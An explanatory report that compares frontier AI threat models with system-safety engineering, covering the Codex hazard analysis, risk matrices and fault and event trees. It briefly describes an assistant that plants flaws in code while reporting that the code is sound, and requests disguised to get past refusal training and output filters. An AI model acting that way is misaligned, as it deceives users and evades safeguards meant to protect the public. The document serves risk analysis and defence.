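# Combining frontier AI threat models with system-level safety analysis

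## Two ways to analyse the risks of frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, reason, program and operate other software. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, usually called frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, notes that these frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, under which the company takes certain safety or security measures if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

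A second approach, system safety, comes from engineering. Engineers developed it during the twentieth century as missiles, aircraft and power plants grew more complex. System safety engineers study how accidents arise from interactions among equipment, software, operators, managers and regulators. Some researchers now apply this approach to AI. Analysts using the two approaches can find quite different problems in the same product.

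### One assistant, two analyses

A hypothetical general assistant answers questions for the public and writes code. Paying customers can let it run that code and change their own software directly.

A company that works from threat models starts with a severe harm and describes how an AI model could cause it. Each threat model names the actor, the capability needed and the outcome. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how Google DeepMind does this for misuse, which it defines as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Analysts work out who the attacker might be, what the attacker would do with the model and how much damage would follow. They then identify which capabilities can serve as a proxy for the risk of severe harm, and testers measure those capabilities.

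For the assistant, the actor might be a criminal group with ordinary programming skills. The capability is finding unknown flaws in the control software of an electricity grid and writing attacks that exploit them. The path runs from a utility's office network to its control system, which the group uses to shut down substations. The outcome is a regional blackout that lasts weeks and kills many people. The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it requires extra safeguards or a new risk decision. The threshold might be that the assistant can complete the whole attack on a realistic test network without expert help.

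If the assistant falls well short of the threshold, the company can argue that this catastrophe is implausible because the model lacks the ability. If it reaches the threshold, the company needs safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures to prevent or reduce a loss. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, monitor use, restrict the riskiest functions to vetted customers and guard the model's files against theft. The remaining risk is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

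OpenAI's framework has the same order of steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company frameworks, quotes OpenAI's commitment to maintain a threat model, approved by its internal Safety Advisory Group, for each category of risk it tracks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The graders gave that definition only partial credit because OpenAI had not explicitly linked its thresholds to it.

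Misalignment needs its own threat model because the model takes the attacker's place. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and they read "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model picked up in training. For example, the assistant might plant a flaw in a customer's program and report that the program is sound. They also list mistakes and structural risks as risk areas, but leave both outside the paper's scope. They argue that standard engineering practice already makes severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, none of which is solely at fault, and often call for norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

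A system-safety engineer would start near the point where Shah and colleagues stop. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, tell analysts to begin with losses. A loss is any outcome that the people affected regard as unacceptable, and it can be a death, a leak of private data or a ruined reputation. The analyst next identifies the states of the system that could lead to those losses, and then maps who controls what. Anyone in control of something needs a way to act on it, and also needs feedback about its condition. For the assistant, an invented but unremarkable arrangement might look like this:

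| Who | What they can stop | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's programmer | The current task | A short summary of each change |
| The customer's administrator | All access to the customer's systems | A monthly usage report |
| The AI company's support staff | Nothing | Complaints, one at a time |
| The AI company's head of product | The whole release | Ratings and growth figures |
| Volunteers who maintain free software | Only what enters their own project | Faulty patches, which they must read and reject |

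Leveson and Thomas remark that the drawing alone can make flaws obvious, for instance where feedback goes to people who have no power to act on it. Here the warnings reach the support staff, who cannot withdraw the release, but not the head of product, who can. The volunteers have no contract with the company. Each faulty patch takes one of them perhaps ten minutes. Over a year and thousands of projects the lost time is large, but it will not appear in any incident report. This is diffuse harm, which is spread over many people, often small in each case and hard to trace to one event.

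A system can cause a loss even when none of its parts fails. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars ashore. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, so the ferries' movement disabled the parked cars. Every part had worked as designed. This is why safety engineers call safety an emergent property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the idea to AI, says that such a property has a simple description at the level of the whole system and an awkward one at the level of its components.

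Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, concludes that an AI model's reliability is different from its safety. A highly accurate face-recognition system can be a reliable tool for persecution. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flights remain safe because crews get fresh measurements and have trained for sudden changes.

### Two meanings of "hazard"

People from the two traditions can misunderstand each other because "hazard" has several definitions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a model's latent capabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a hazard is the source of a risk, the first link in a causal chain that ends in harm. This is close to the definition in the international safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, a potential source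 of harm. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm.

None of these would satisfy Leveson and Thomas. They define a hazard as a system state that designers want to prevent and that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. One example is two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because aircraft exist to fly. "Brake failure" is not one either, because it concerns a single component and is a possible cause of a hazard.

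A risk modeller would therefore classify the assistant's skill at finding software flaws as a hazard, but a system-safety engineer would not. Customers pay for that skill because they have to find flaws before they can repair them. The engineer would look for a hazardous condition of the whole system, such as "unvetted users can direct attacks at systems they do not own" or "code reaches live systems before anyone has reviewed it".

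What analysts call the hazard can affect which safeguards they choose, because the first line of defence in safety engineering is to eliminate the hazard. Analysts who call the model's skill the hazard will think first of removing that skill, but Shah and colleagues report that this has so far proved elusive and may also damage useful work. Those who call the system state the hazard have more places to intervene, including access rules, review steps and the authority to halt a release.

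*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the International Organization for Standardization's term "risk source", which means an element that can give rise to risk alone or in combination with others. The term covers both a model's capability and confusion over who has authority to decide. From here on, this report calls a capability a risk source and a dangerous state of the system a hazard, except when discussing an author's own usage.

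### Why pair them

Jackson et al. and Touzet et al. both call capabilities hazards, but they insist that a capability is not itself a risk. Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a capability test gives neither. Touzet et al. treat test scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups a year try to attack a grid, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack costs $1 billion. The expected loss is 20 × 0.001 × $1 billion, or $20 million a year. If twice as many groups try once the assistant is available, and each is three times as likely to succeed, the expected loss rises to 40 × 0.003 × $1 billion, or $120 million. If the utilities repair their software quickly enough to hold the chance of success at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $40 million. The assistant's test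 score is the same in the last two cases because they differ only in how people outside the AI company behave, which no test of the model can measure. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn that capability tests alone can lead to overestimates of risk as well as underestimates.

Older industries set limits on harm or dangerous failure. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues find that these companies' frameworks cover the context of deployment, and what a product allows the model to do, less systematically. A company could give an assistant permission to change live systems without review and still be below every threshold, because the model itself would be unchanged.

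Evidence from present use is also incomplete. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract publicity, and Ziosi and colleagues add that past incidents cannot reflect those yet to occur. For example, if no customer's assistant has ever attacked a power grid, a study of customers' complaints will contain nothing about such attacks. Shah and colleagues treat severe risks separately because a developer cannot wait for such harms to occur before deciding how to prevent them.

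This second gap is more a limitation of studies of present deployments than of system-level analysis in general. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting their method at the concept stage, before any accidents have happened, and say it can reveal dangers that engineers used to discover only in operation. But an analyst who does not know what the next model will be able to do can hardly foresee how it might affect the people and machines around it. Threat models and capability tests supply that knowledge. An analyst needs both these and the map of control to examine who would find out if the next version of the assistant passed the grid test on a Friday night, who could hold back the release, and how long that would take.

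### A worry on each side

People who work on catastrophic risk have reason to fear that a broader analysis would dilute their effort. Unlike small harms, a catastrophe that has not happened produces no complaints, statistics or customers threatening to leave, and it is one row among many in a risk register (a table of risks with their ratings, safeguards and owners). Shah and colleagues do not make this argument outright, but they limit their work to severe harm because they think it needs a radically different approach to mitigation, while granting that other risks matter too. The system-safety method of Leveson and Thomas partly addresses the concern by letting stakeholders rank their losses and by merging hazards once a list grows beyond about seven to ten, though somebody must still decide what stays on the list.

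Critics on the other side argue that thresholds narrow what counts as safety. Dobbe criticises the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report for defining an AI system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, leaving out the people who use it. He argues that this definition leads analysts to overlook remedies such as training requirements, working protocols and outright bans. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a related problem about severity. AI safety cases are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and one influential proposal for them counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. That excludes a model that flatters its users and causes some of them psychological harm. They ask whether a flaw in a model's goals becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches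 that scale, and who decides. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

Dobbe's stronger claim, that nothing can be said about safety without the context of use, goes too far in one important case. If a model cannot carry out any step of an attack, no arrangement of users and managers will make it do so, and a good test can rule out that path to harm without a study of the deployment. But this inability is hard to establish because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. The result of a capability test thus depends partly on assumptions about deployment, which someone who knows how people use the product needs to check.

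Since 2022, companies, researchers and regulators have tried to combine the two kinds of analysis in several ways, and some episodes have shown what happens when the two are kept separate. The same three questions apply to each case: what did the threat model and the system-level analysis each contribute, which danger did each miss, and did anyone decide differently as a result, by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or withdrawing a product? The last question guards against what safety engineers call "paper safety", a phrase Feakins and colleagues use for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the organisation already meant to do.

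## OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis of Codex and the problem of ranking unlike harms

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by OpenAI to combine capability tests with system-safety analysis. Codex was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, where programmers store and share software. Programmers could use Codex through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as they type, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. To assess the risks of offering such a model to users, OpenAI borrowed the form of its analysis from American military engineering and based its probability estimates on tests of what Codex could do.

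### From test results to a rating

Khlaaf and colleagues began with the tests, an order they admit may seem counter-intuitive. Engineers who analyse the hazards of a pump or an aircraft already know roughly what it can do and how it tends to fail. Nobody yet knew this about large language models, so the team had to find out before estimating how likely any harm was.

The tests explored how demanding an instruction could become before Codex stopped producing correct programs. Some instructions are demanding because they are abstract. The requirements for an aircraft, for example, leave the programmer far more to decide than a request to sort a list. Others require difficult reasoning, such as working out how to coordinate simultaneous processes or keep secret data from the wrong user. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed every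 time it tried to coordinate simultaneous processes. It did well at small tasks such as generating random numbers and wrote useful routine code for machine learning, but it could not design a large system with many modules. An expert had to judge the outputs by hand, and whether Codex got the answer right often depended on a single word in the instruction.

The analysts then looked for hazards in six areas: uses of the model, mismatches between its behaviour and the user's intentions, the design of the product, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They found hazards that testing the model could not reveal, including code that breaches a licence, the possible loss of programming jobs, and a habit the team called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which programmers trust the model so much that they miss details they would have noticed when working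 by hand.

The analysis was meant to prevent four kinds of loss. Direct harm includes physical and psychological injury, damage to property, violations of human rights and the erosion of democratic structures. Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation covers output that is a significant cause of someone harming others or themselves. Discriminatory harm means contributing to systemic harm against a group of people. Consequential error is false or baseless information that leads people or institutions into misjudgements that damage somebody's quality of life. A tool that claims to detect criminals from their appearance would count as consequential error, but a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating would not.

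The analysts gave each hazard a severity from 1 to 4. Severity 1, catastrophic, starts at a single death. Severity 2, critical, includes harm that puts several people in hospital and serious errors that affect many. Severity 3, major, includes an injury or serious errors that affect a few, and severity 4, minor, leaves no long-term harm. Each hazard also had a probability from A, frequent, to E, improbable, which the analysts estimated partly from the test results. The number and letter together form the hazard's risk index, and the index determines what managers must do:

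| Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Management review |
| B Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Management review |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Management review | Acceptable |
| E Improbable | Management review | Management review | Management review | Acceptable |

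"Unacceptable" means the company must stop operations and fix the problem at once. "Undesirable" means upper management must decide whether to accept the risk. *MIL-STD-882C*, a US military safety standard, includes the same grid as an example, with a warning that such examples do not fit every programme.

### The three published rows

Khlaaf and colleagues published three rows of their table as a simplified sample. The most severe row covers help with weapons and other safety-critical systems. In this scenario, a user gives Codex a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system, Codex writes some of the working parts, and people die. The team rated this hazard 1E, meaning it would be catastrophic but was improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Their safeguards were a limit on how many requests a user could make and a restriction on nested and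 helper functions, the small pieces from which programmers build larger programs. With these safeguards, the rating became 3E, which is less severe but still improbable.

The analysts first rated the hazard of biased code 2B. In one example, Codex suggests code that assumes there are only two genders, and the finished application misgenders some of the people it classifies. The analysts lowered the rating to 2C after listing four mitigations, which were rules on access and use, blocks on certain completions, documentation of the model's limits, and more careful selection of training data.

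Buggy completions also went from 2B to 2C. Here a programmer enters code with a small mistake, and Copilot continues it with further defects that endanger the security and privacy of the program's users. The safeguards included tools that check code for security flaws and training to block malicious suggestions.

Surprisingly, the grid initially rated both biased and buggy code as unacceptable, while the possible catastrophe needed only a management review. This order was defensible in 2022, because a separate study had already shown that Copilot suggested vulnerable code, whereas Codex could not have designed a weapon's control system. Analysts who considered only catastrophic threat models could have passed Codex because it was not capable enough, without examining the biased and buggy code it could produce.

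The ratings after safeguards are harder to defend. A limit on requests should make a harmful project slower or less likely, but the analysts recorded the benefit as a fall in severity, from deaths to a few injuries at worst. They don't explain why, but they may have done so because E is the lowest probability on the scale, so they could not record a further reduction. The change did not affect the decision, since 1E and 3E both call for management review. For bias and bugs, the single step from 2B to 2C changed a compulsory halt into a choice for upper management.

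It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI acted on these ratings. Khlaaf and colleagues do not report a delayed release, identify the safeguards in the released product or say who accepted the residual risk. They recommend making that risk as low as reasonably practicable, an established principle that weighs the safety gained against the cost. They describe the effect of each safeguard on the ratings as an open question.

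### Why the weapons rating expired

The 1E rating depended on a judgement about Codex's limits that does not hold for current models. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A company that copied the 1E rating to one of these models would have no evidence for the E.

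A weapon also requires materials, hardware and people who can assemble it, so this does not make the catastrophe probable. But analysts would have to look for those obstacles and judge their strength, which the Codex team did not need to do. If the analysts moved the rating one step, to 1D, upper management would have to decide whether to accept the risk, and at 1C the company would have to halt operations.

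Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and they listed continuous evaluation of its capabilities as the check on this hazard. A capability threshold from threat modelling could make that check more definite. Analysts could note beside the 1E rating that it no longer holds once a model can build a working program from a system-level specification. They could then test every new model for that ability and revisit the hazard table if one has it.

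Better coding ability also changes the rows for everyday harms. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes per page, but programmers who trust it may read less of what it writes and give it larger jobs. So analysts cannot tell from a coding test alone whether the number of flaws in live software will rise or fall.

*MIL-STD-882C* also cautions that the probability of a software function failing is difficult to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It therefore recommends that initial assessments combine severity with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous equipment. Software that acts alone, with no possibility of intervention, needs more analysis and testing than software whose commands a person must complete and that has several independent protections in place. On this scale, the same model would rate differently as a tool that suggests code than as an agent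 that changes a power station's control software without review, a difference that the Codex index does not mark separately.

### A pandemic and bad medical advice

Companies face the same difficulty whenever they put catastrophic and diffuse harms in one risk register. Expected harm is a poor common measure when one of the probabilities is little more than a guess.

Imagine a health assistant with 100 million users. Its maker estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that somebody will use the model to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. It also estimates that bad medical advice gives each user a 1 in a million chance of dying in any year. The expected deaths are equal:

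- Pandemic: 1/100,000 × 10,000,000 = 100 deaths a year
- Bad advice: 1/1,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

Now suppose that one analyst estimates the chance of the pandemic at 1 in 10,000. Its expected toll rises to 1,000 deaths a year, and it goes to the top of the register. If another analyst estimates the chance at 1 in a million, the expected toll falls to 10 deaths a year and bad advice goes to the top, even though the model and its users are the same.

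A decade without such a pandemic would be almost no evidence for either estimate, because the chance of such a decade is about 99.9% on the higher estimate and 99.999% on the lower one.

Deaths from bad advice are easier to study, though still hard to detect. If the cases are independent, the yearly total will usually fall between 80 and 120, so a company that could count them could tell whether a safeguard had halved the total. But if 8 in every 1,000 users die each year from all causes, that is 800,000 deaths, and chance alone makes that figure vary by around 900, so another 100 would not stand out. The company would learn of them only if somebody investigated individual deaths and asked what advice each person had received.

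Ranking by expected deaths also leaves out some reasons for treating the two risks differently. One argument for giving catastrophes extra weight is that a company can correct bad advice after the first confirmed death but cannot reverse a pandemic. However, deaths from bad advice are almost certain to happen every year, and giving extra weight to speculative disasters would reward people for imagining larger ones. Both arguments have merit, so a company that ranks by expected deaths alone has made a value judgement without discussing it.

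### Known faults of risk matrices

A matrix lets its users choose bands instead of exact numbers, but the bands introduce errors. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematical properties of risk matrices and concluded that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One cause is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. On the Codex scale, one death and 10 million deaths are both severity 1. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, they belong in the same cell, even though the expected deaths are 0.00001 and 100.

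A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. In the example probability bands of *MIL-STD-882C*, B runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and E is anything below 1 in a million. A fault with a 5% chance of putting 20 people in hospital rates 2B, which is unacceptable, although the expected toll is one hospital stay. A pandemic that would kill 10 million people, with a probability just under 1 in a million, has an expected toll of nearly 10 deaths but rates 1E, which is acceptable after a review.

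Cox warns that risk matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that common risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. An AI company's risk register is likely to have this pattern because it includes both daily errors and catastrophes that have never happened.

Different analysts can also give the same risk opposite ratings. For each user of the health assistant, the probability of death from bad advice is 1 in a million, on the border of "improbable", where a management review may be enough. Across all users, at least one such death a year is practically certain, so the risk is rated 1A and the company must stop operations. The probability bands are given without units, such as per user or per year, so the analyst has to choose them.

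*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 faults and proposes fully quantitative methods instead. An ordinal scale ranks harms but does not show how many severity 2 events are as bad as one severity 1 event. Quantitative methods would fix the compression and the reversals, but they would not supply the missing knowledge about the pandemic. A causal model, such as those that the organisation SaferAI has built for cyberattacks, at least lets critics see where the guesses are.

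Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, is more sceptical about the numbers. Leveson argues that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a system whose design, use and surroundings keep changing, and that possible catastrophes with low estimated frequencies get too little attention. For example, the official risk assessment for the Black Hawk helicopter classed the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. It did so partly because the hardware was duplicated, but duplicates share any flaw in their design. An analysis using STPA, the method taught in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, found realistic ways these failures could occur. Leveson acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from advocates of STPA.

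The article also criticizes the usual practice of rating failures one at a time, because dangerous combinations of low-ranked failures never appear in the matrix. This is relevant to Codex because Khlaaf and colleagues list buggy completions and inattentive programmers as separate hazards, but a flaw is most likely to reach live software when the two occur together.

Leveson proposes rating the hazards of the whole system instead of component failures, and replacing likelihood with the strength of the controls that could prevent those hazards. For the weapons row, the Codex team would then have had to assess how well a limit on requests would restrain a model that had the relevant ability. They might have rated that control as weak from the start.

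### Lists without a ranking

Some organisations list risks and leave the ranking to others. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists twelve risks in alphabetical order, so help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons comes first and confabulation, the confident presentation of false statements, comes second. NIST notes that some risks materialise abruptly and others over long periods, and suggests that organisations may wish to allocate resources by severity and likelihood.

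The profile thus avoids false precision but gives a small safety team little help with its hardest choice. NIST also had to decide, before any ranking, which risks belonged on the list. It considered only risks with an existing base of evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems, so loss of human control is not among the twelve. On biological weapons, it cited research in which language models of the time gave minimal help beyond a search engine. That finding, like the 1E rating for Codex, holds only for the models tested.

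Politics can also change a list. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent document, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST is now revising it. Companies may also ignore NIST's guidance because it is voluntary, whereas the EU's list of systemic risks is tied to legal duties.

### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

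Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that diffuse harms can lead to catastrophes, although the separate rows of a risk register suggest that the two are unconnected. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The decisive hypothesis is that it happens in an abrupt, large-scale event, typically because a superintelligent AI system pursues a harmful goal. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

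In the decisive hypothesis, a single system can reach almost every part of society, and the resources it gains help it gain more. In the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each disturb one area. These disturbances spread along particular links, for example from surveillance to distrust of government, and strengthen one another as the capacity to recover declines.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven attack then cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

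An invented example shows how a register could miss this. Suppose the chance of a continental blackout is 1 in 1,000 a year. In a society with sound institutions, 1 in 10,000 such blackouts leads to permanent collapse, but in a society where trust has broken down, 1 in 100 does. The yearly chance of collapse is then 1 in 10 million in the sound society and 1 in 100,000 in the weakened one, so the loss of trust has multiplied the risk by 100. A company that had entered "loss of trust" as a minor harm in a separate row would not see that effect.

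One objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points out that COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains across the globe. This supports the claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

It may also be impossible to track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. However, she leaves the critical thresholds for later research and describes calculating the probabilities as an unsolved problem. Analysts therefore cannot yet derive a figure from the accumulative hypothesis to put in a register. They can still record how the rows are connected, for instance by noting beside "loss of trust" which emergencies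 would become harder to manage. The diffuse harms also deserve attention even if they never contribute to a collapse.

Kasirzadeh uses the term "risk fragmentation problem" for the present division of labour, in which specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophes use separate methods and risks can build up unnoticed between them. Kasirzadeh proposes that central bodies oversee the development of advanced AI, while a network of other bodies monitors particular sectors and shares its findings.

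### Separate registers and separate limits

The British government already divides its risks in a similar way. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which the Cabinet Office defines as discrete events that require an emergency response. Chronic risks gradually erode the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. The government thinks they need a separate process, and its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them.

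AI does not fit neatly into the division between acute and chronic risks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Jarvis (2026) explained that the government treats AI as a chronic risk. The same answer mentioned another register, kept by the science and technology department, which covers the full range of AI risks, including scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Such a loss could well be a sudden emergency, so the department has put acute and chronic risks back into one list, where somebody must again compare them.

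Separate registers keep a rare catastrophe from being crowded out by hundreds of complaints, but a company still has to address both from one budget. That shared budget is the best argument for a single register, and NIST makes a version of it in draft guidance that it announced in October 2026. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), organisations should express technology risks, from privacy to superintelligence, in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can allocate resources among them.

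Describing harm in financial terms works well for a data breach but badly for the hypothetical pandemic, because a company can hardly lose more than it owns. A disaster that kills 10,000 people and one that kills 10 million may both appear in its accounts as bankruptcy.

A separate limit for intolerable outcomes removes the need to value all harms on a common scale. The company, or preferably a regulator, decides which outcomes no commercial benefit can justify and caps their probability, much as aviation authorities do for catastrophic failures. Only risks below the cap enter the ordinary ranking.

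*MIL-STD-882C* contains a simpler rule of this kind. It requires contractors to resolve catastrophic and critical hazards by changing the design or adding safety devices, however unlikely those hazards are. In one of its example tables, a programme executive officer decides whether to accept the risk of an improbable catastrophe, while the lower-ranking programme manager decides whether to accept that of an improbable marginal harm. The Codex grid treats these two risks alike.

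In the health assistant example, the ceiling for any event that kills more than a million people might be 1 in a million a year. The estimated pandemic risk is 1 in 100,000, ten times the ceiling, so the company must reduce it or withhold the product. Bad medical advice has its own staff and its own target, perhaps to halve confirmed deaths within a year. Under this rule, the company may have to spend money on the pandemic risk that, by its own estimates, would have saved more lives if spent on improving the medical advice.

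The disagreement between the two analysts no longer determines whether anyone works on the problem of bad advice, but it still determines whether the company may release the model. An estimate of 1 in a million would just meet the limit, while 1 in 10,000 would exceed it a hundredfold. A company that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. The limit should therefore apply to the high end of the plausible range. People who do not answer to the product's managers should set that range and show how they reached it.

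## Fault trees, bow-tie diagrams and failure mode analysis applied to advanced AI

A company that sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe needs a way to estimate that probability. Engineers who design reactors and aircraft break an accident into smaller events that they can test or count, map how these events combine, and calculate the accident's probability from the probabilities of those events. Their standard techniques include fault trees, event trees, bow-tie diagrams, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

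The earlier scenario of a criminal group attacking an electricity grid can illustrate all four. Suppose the AI company finds that its assistant can write code for breaking into the utility's network. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, and a separate program, the output filter, checks each answer before the user sees it. The numbers in this example are invented.

### Fault trees

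To build a fault tree, an analyst writes one unwanted event at the top, in this case "the group gets working attack code", and lists its immediate causes below. Logic gates join the causes. An AND gate means every cause beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst then lists the causes of each cause, and stops at events whose probability somebody can test or estimate.

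Here the top gate is an OR because the group can get the code in two ways. It can use the public service, which works only if the model fails to refuse and the filter misses the answer, or it can steal the model's files and run a copy without safeguards.

The analyst next looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. In this tree, one set is a failed refusal together with a missed answer, and the other is theft alone. Touzet and colleagues suggest that analysts quantify and mitigate such sets first, because they mark the most critical vulnerabilities. Theft deserves particular attention because no other safeguard would then prevent the top event.

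Analysts often calculate the probability of an AND gate by multiplying the probabilities of the events beneath it. Suppose refusal fails 10% of the time and the filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If the two failures are independent, the group gets the code in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of its attempts.

But a group that wants to get past the refusal will disguise its request, perhaps by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces, and the same disguise may fool the filter. If the filter misses half of the cases in which refusal has failed, the probability that both fail is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%, which is ten times the first estimate.

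The filter could pass its own test and still perform this badly. Suppose testers switch off the model's refusals, collect 1,000 harmful answers and run the filter on them. The filter catches all 900 answers to requests that the normal model would have refused, and misses 50 of the other 100. Its overall miss rate is the advertised 5%, but real attackers would receive all 50 of the answers it missed. The company would have learned more by testing the filter only on answers to requests that the normal model does not refuse.

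Attackers can also try again. Over 100 independent attempts, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 39% chance of at least one success, and a 5% chance becomes more than 99%. These figures may be too low because they assume every attempt is equally likely to succeed, whereas Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from their failures.

Drawing the gates also requires analysts to specify how they think events combine to cause harm. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI-driven disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The AI produces convincing fakes AND human overseers fail to detect them OR micro-targeting delivers the material to persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify it. The sketch does not show which events each gate joins. If the AND gate joins only the first two events, micro-targeting alone could destabilise the election,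 and better detection of fakes would block only one of three routes. If the campaign needs undetected fakes and also one of the two means of distribution, better detection would block every route.

### Event trees

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and splits in two at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a nuclear reactor that loses its coolant, after which safety systems and operators may each succeed or fail.

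In the utility scenario, the initiating event is that the group gets the code. The AI company has a 40% chance of spotting the misuse and warning the utility in time. Without a warning, the utility's defences have a 70% chance of stopping the intrusion. If they fail, operators have an 80% chance of restoring power within hours.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The utility gets a warning in time | 0.40 | 40% |
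| No warning, but the defences hold | 0.60 × 0.70 | 42% |
| A blackout that lasts hours | 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80 | 14.4% |
| A blackout that lasts weeks | 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 3.6% |

Analysts often combine fault trees with event trees. With the fault tree's estimate of 0.5%, the chance that one request leads to a long blackout is 0.005 × 0.036, or about 1 in 5,600. With the estimate of 5%, it is about 1 in 560. The utility is the same in both calculations, so an expert on power grids could check every branch of the event tree and miss the error in the fault tree.

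### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows the causes and consequences of an unwanted event in one picture. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes how to make one. Analysts write the event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. They place preventive controls between each cause and the event, and reactive controls, which limit the damage, between the event and each consequence. More elaborate versions also show the conditions that could weaken a control, and the training, audits and maintenance that keep it working.

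In the utility scenario, the causes are disguised requests and theft of the model's files. Refusal training and the filter are on the line from disguised requests, and computer security is on the line from theft. The right side shows the warning to the utility, the utility's defences and the operators' plan for restoring power. The diagram makes it easy to see which lines have only one control or none.

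Whether a barrier in a bow-tie diagram is preventive or reactive depends on where analysts place the central event. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, outline a bow-tie for an AI model that provides information on making biological weapons, and class censoring outputs as a reactive barrier. That makes sense if the central event is the model producing the text, but if the event is the user receiving it, the barrier is preventive. A company that draws this barrier on both sides of the event will count it twice.

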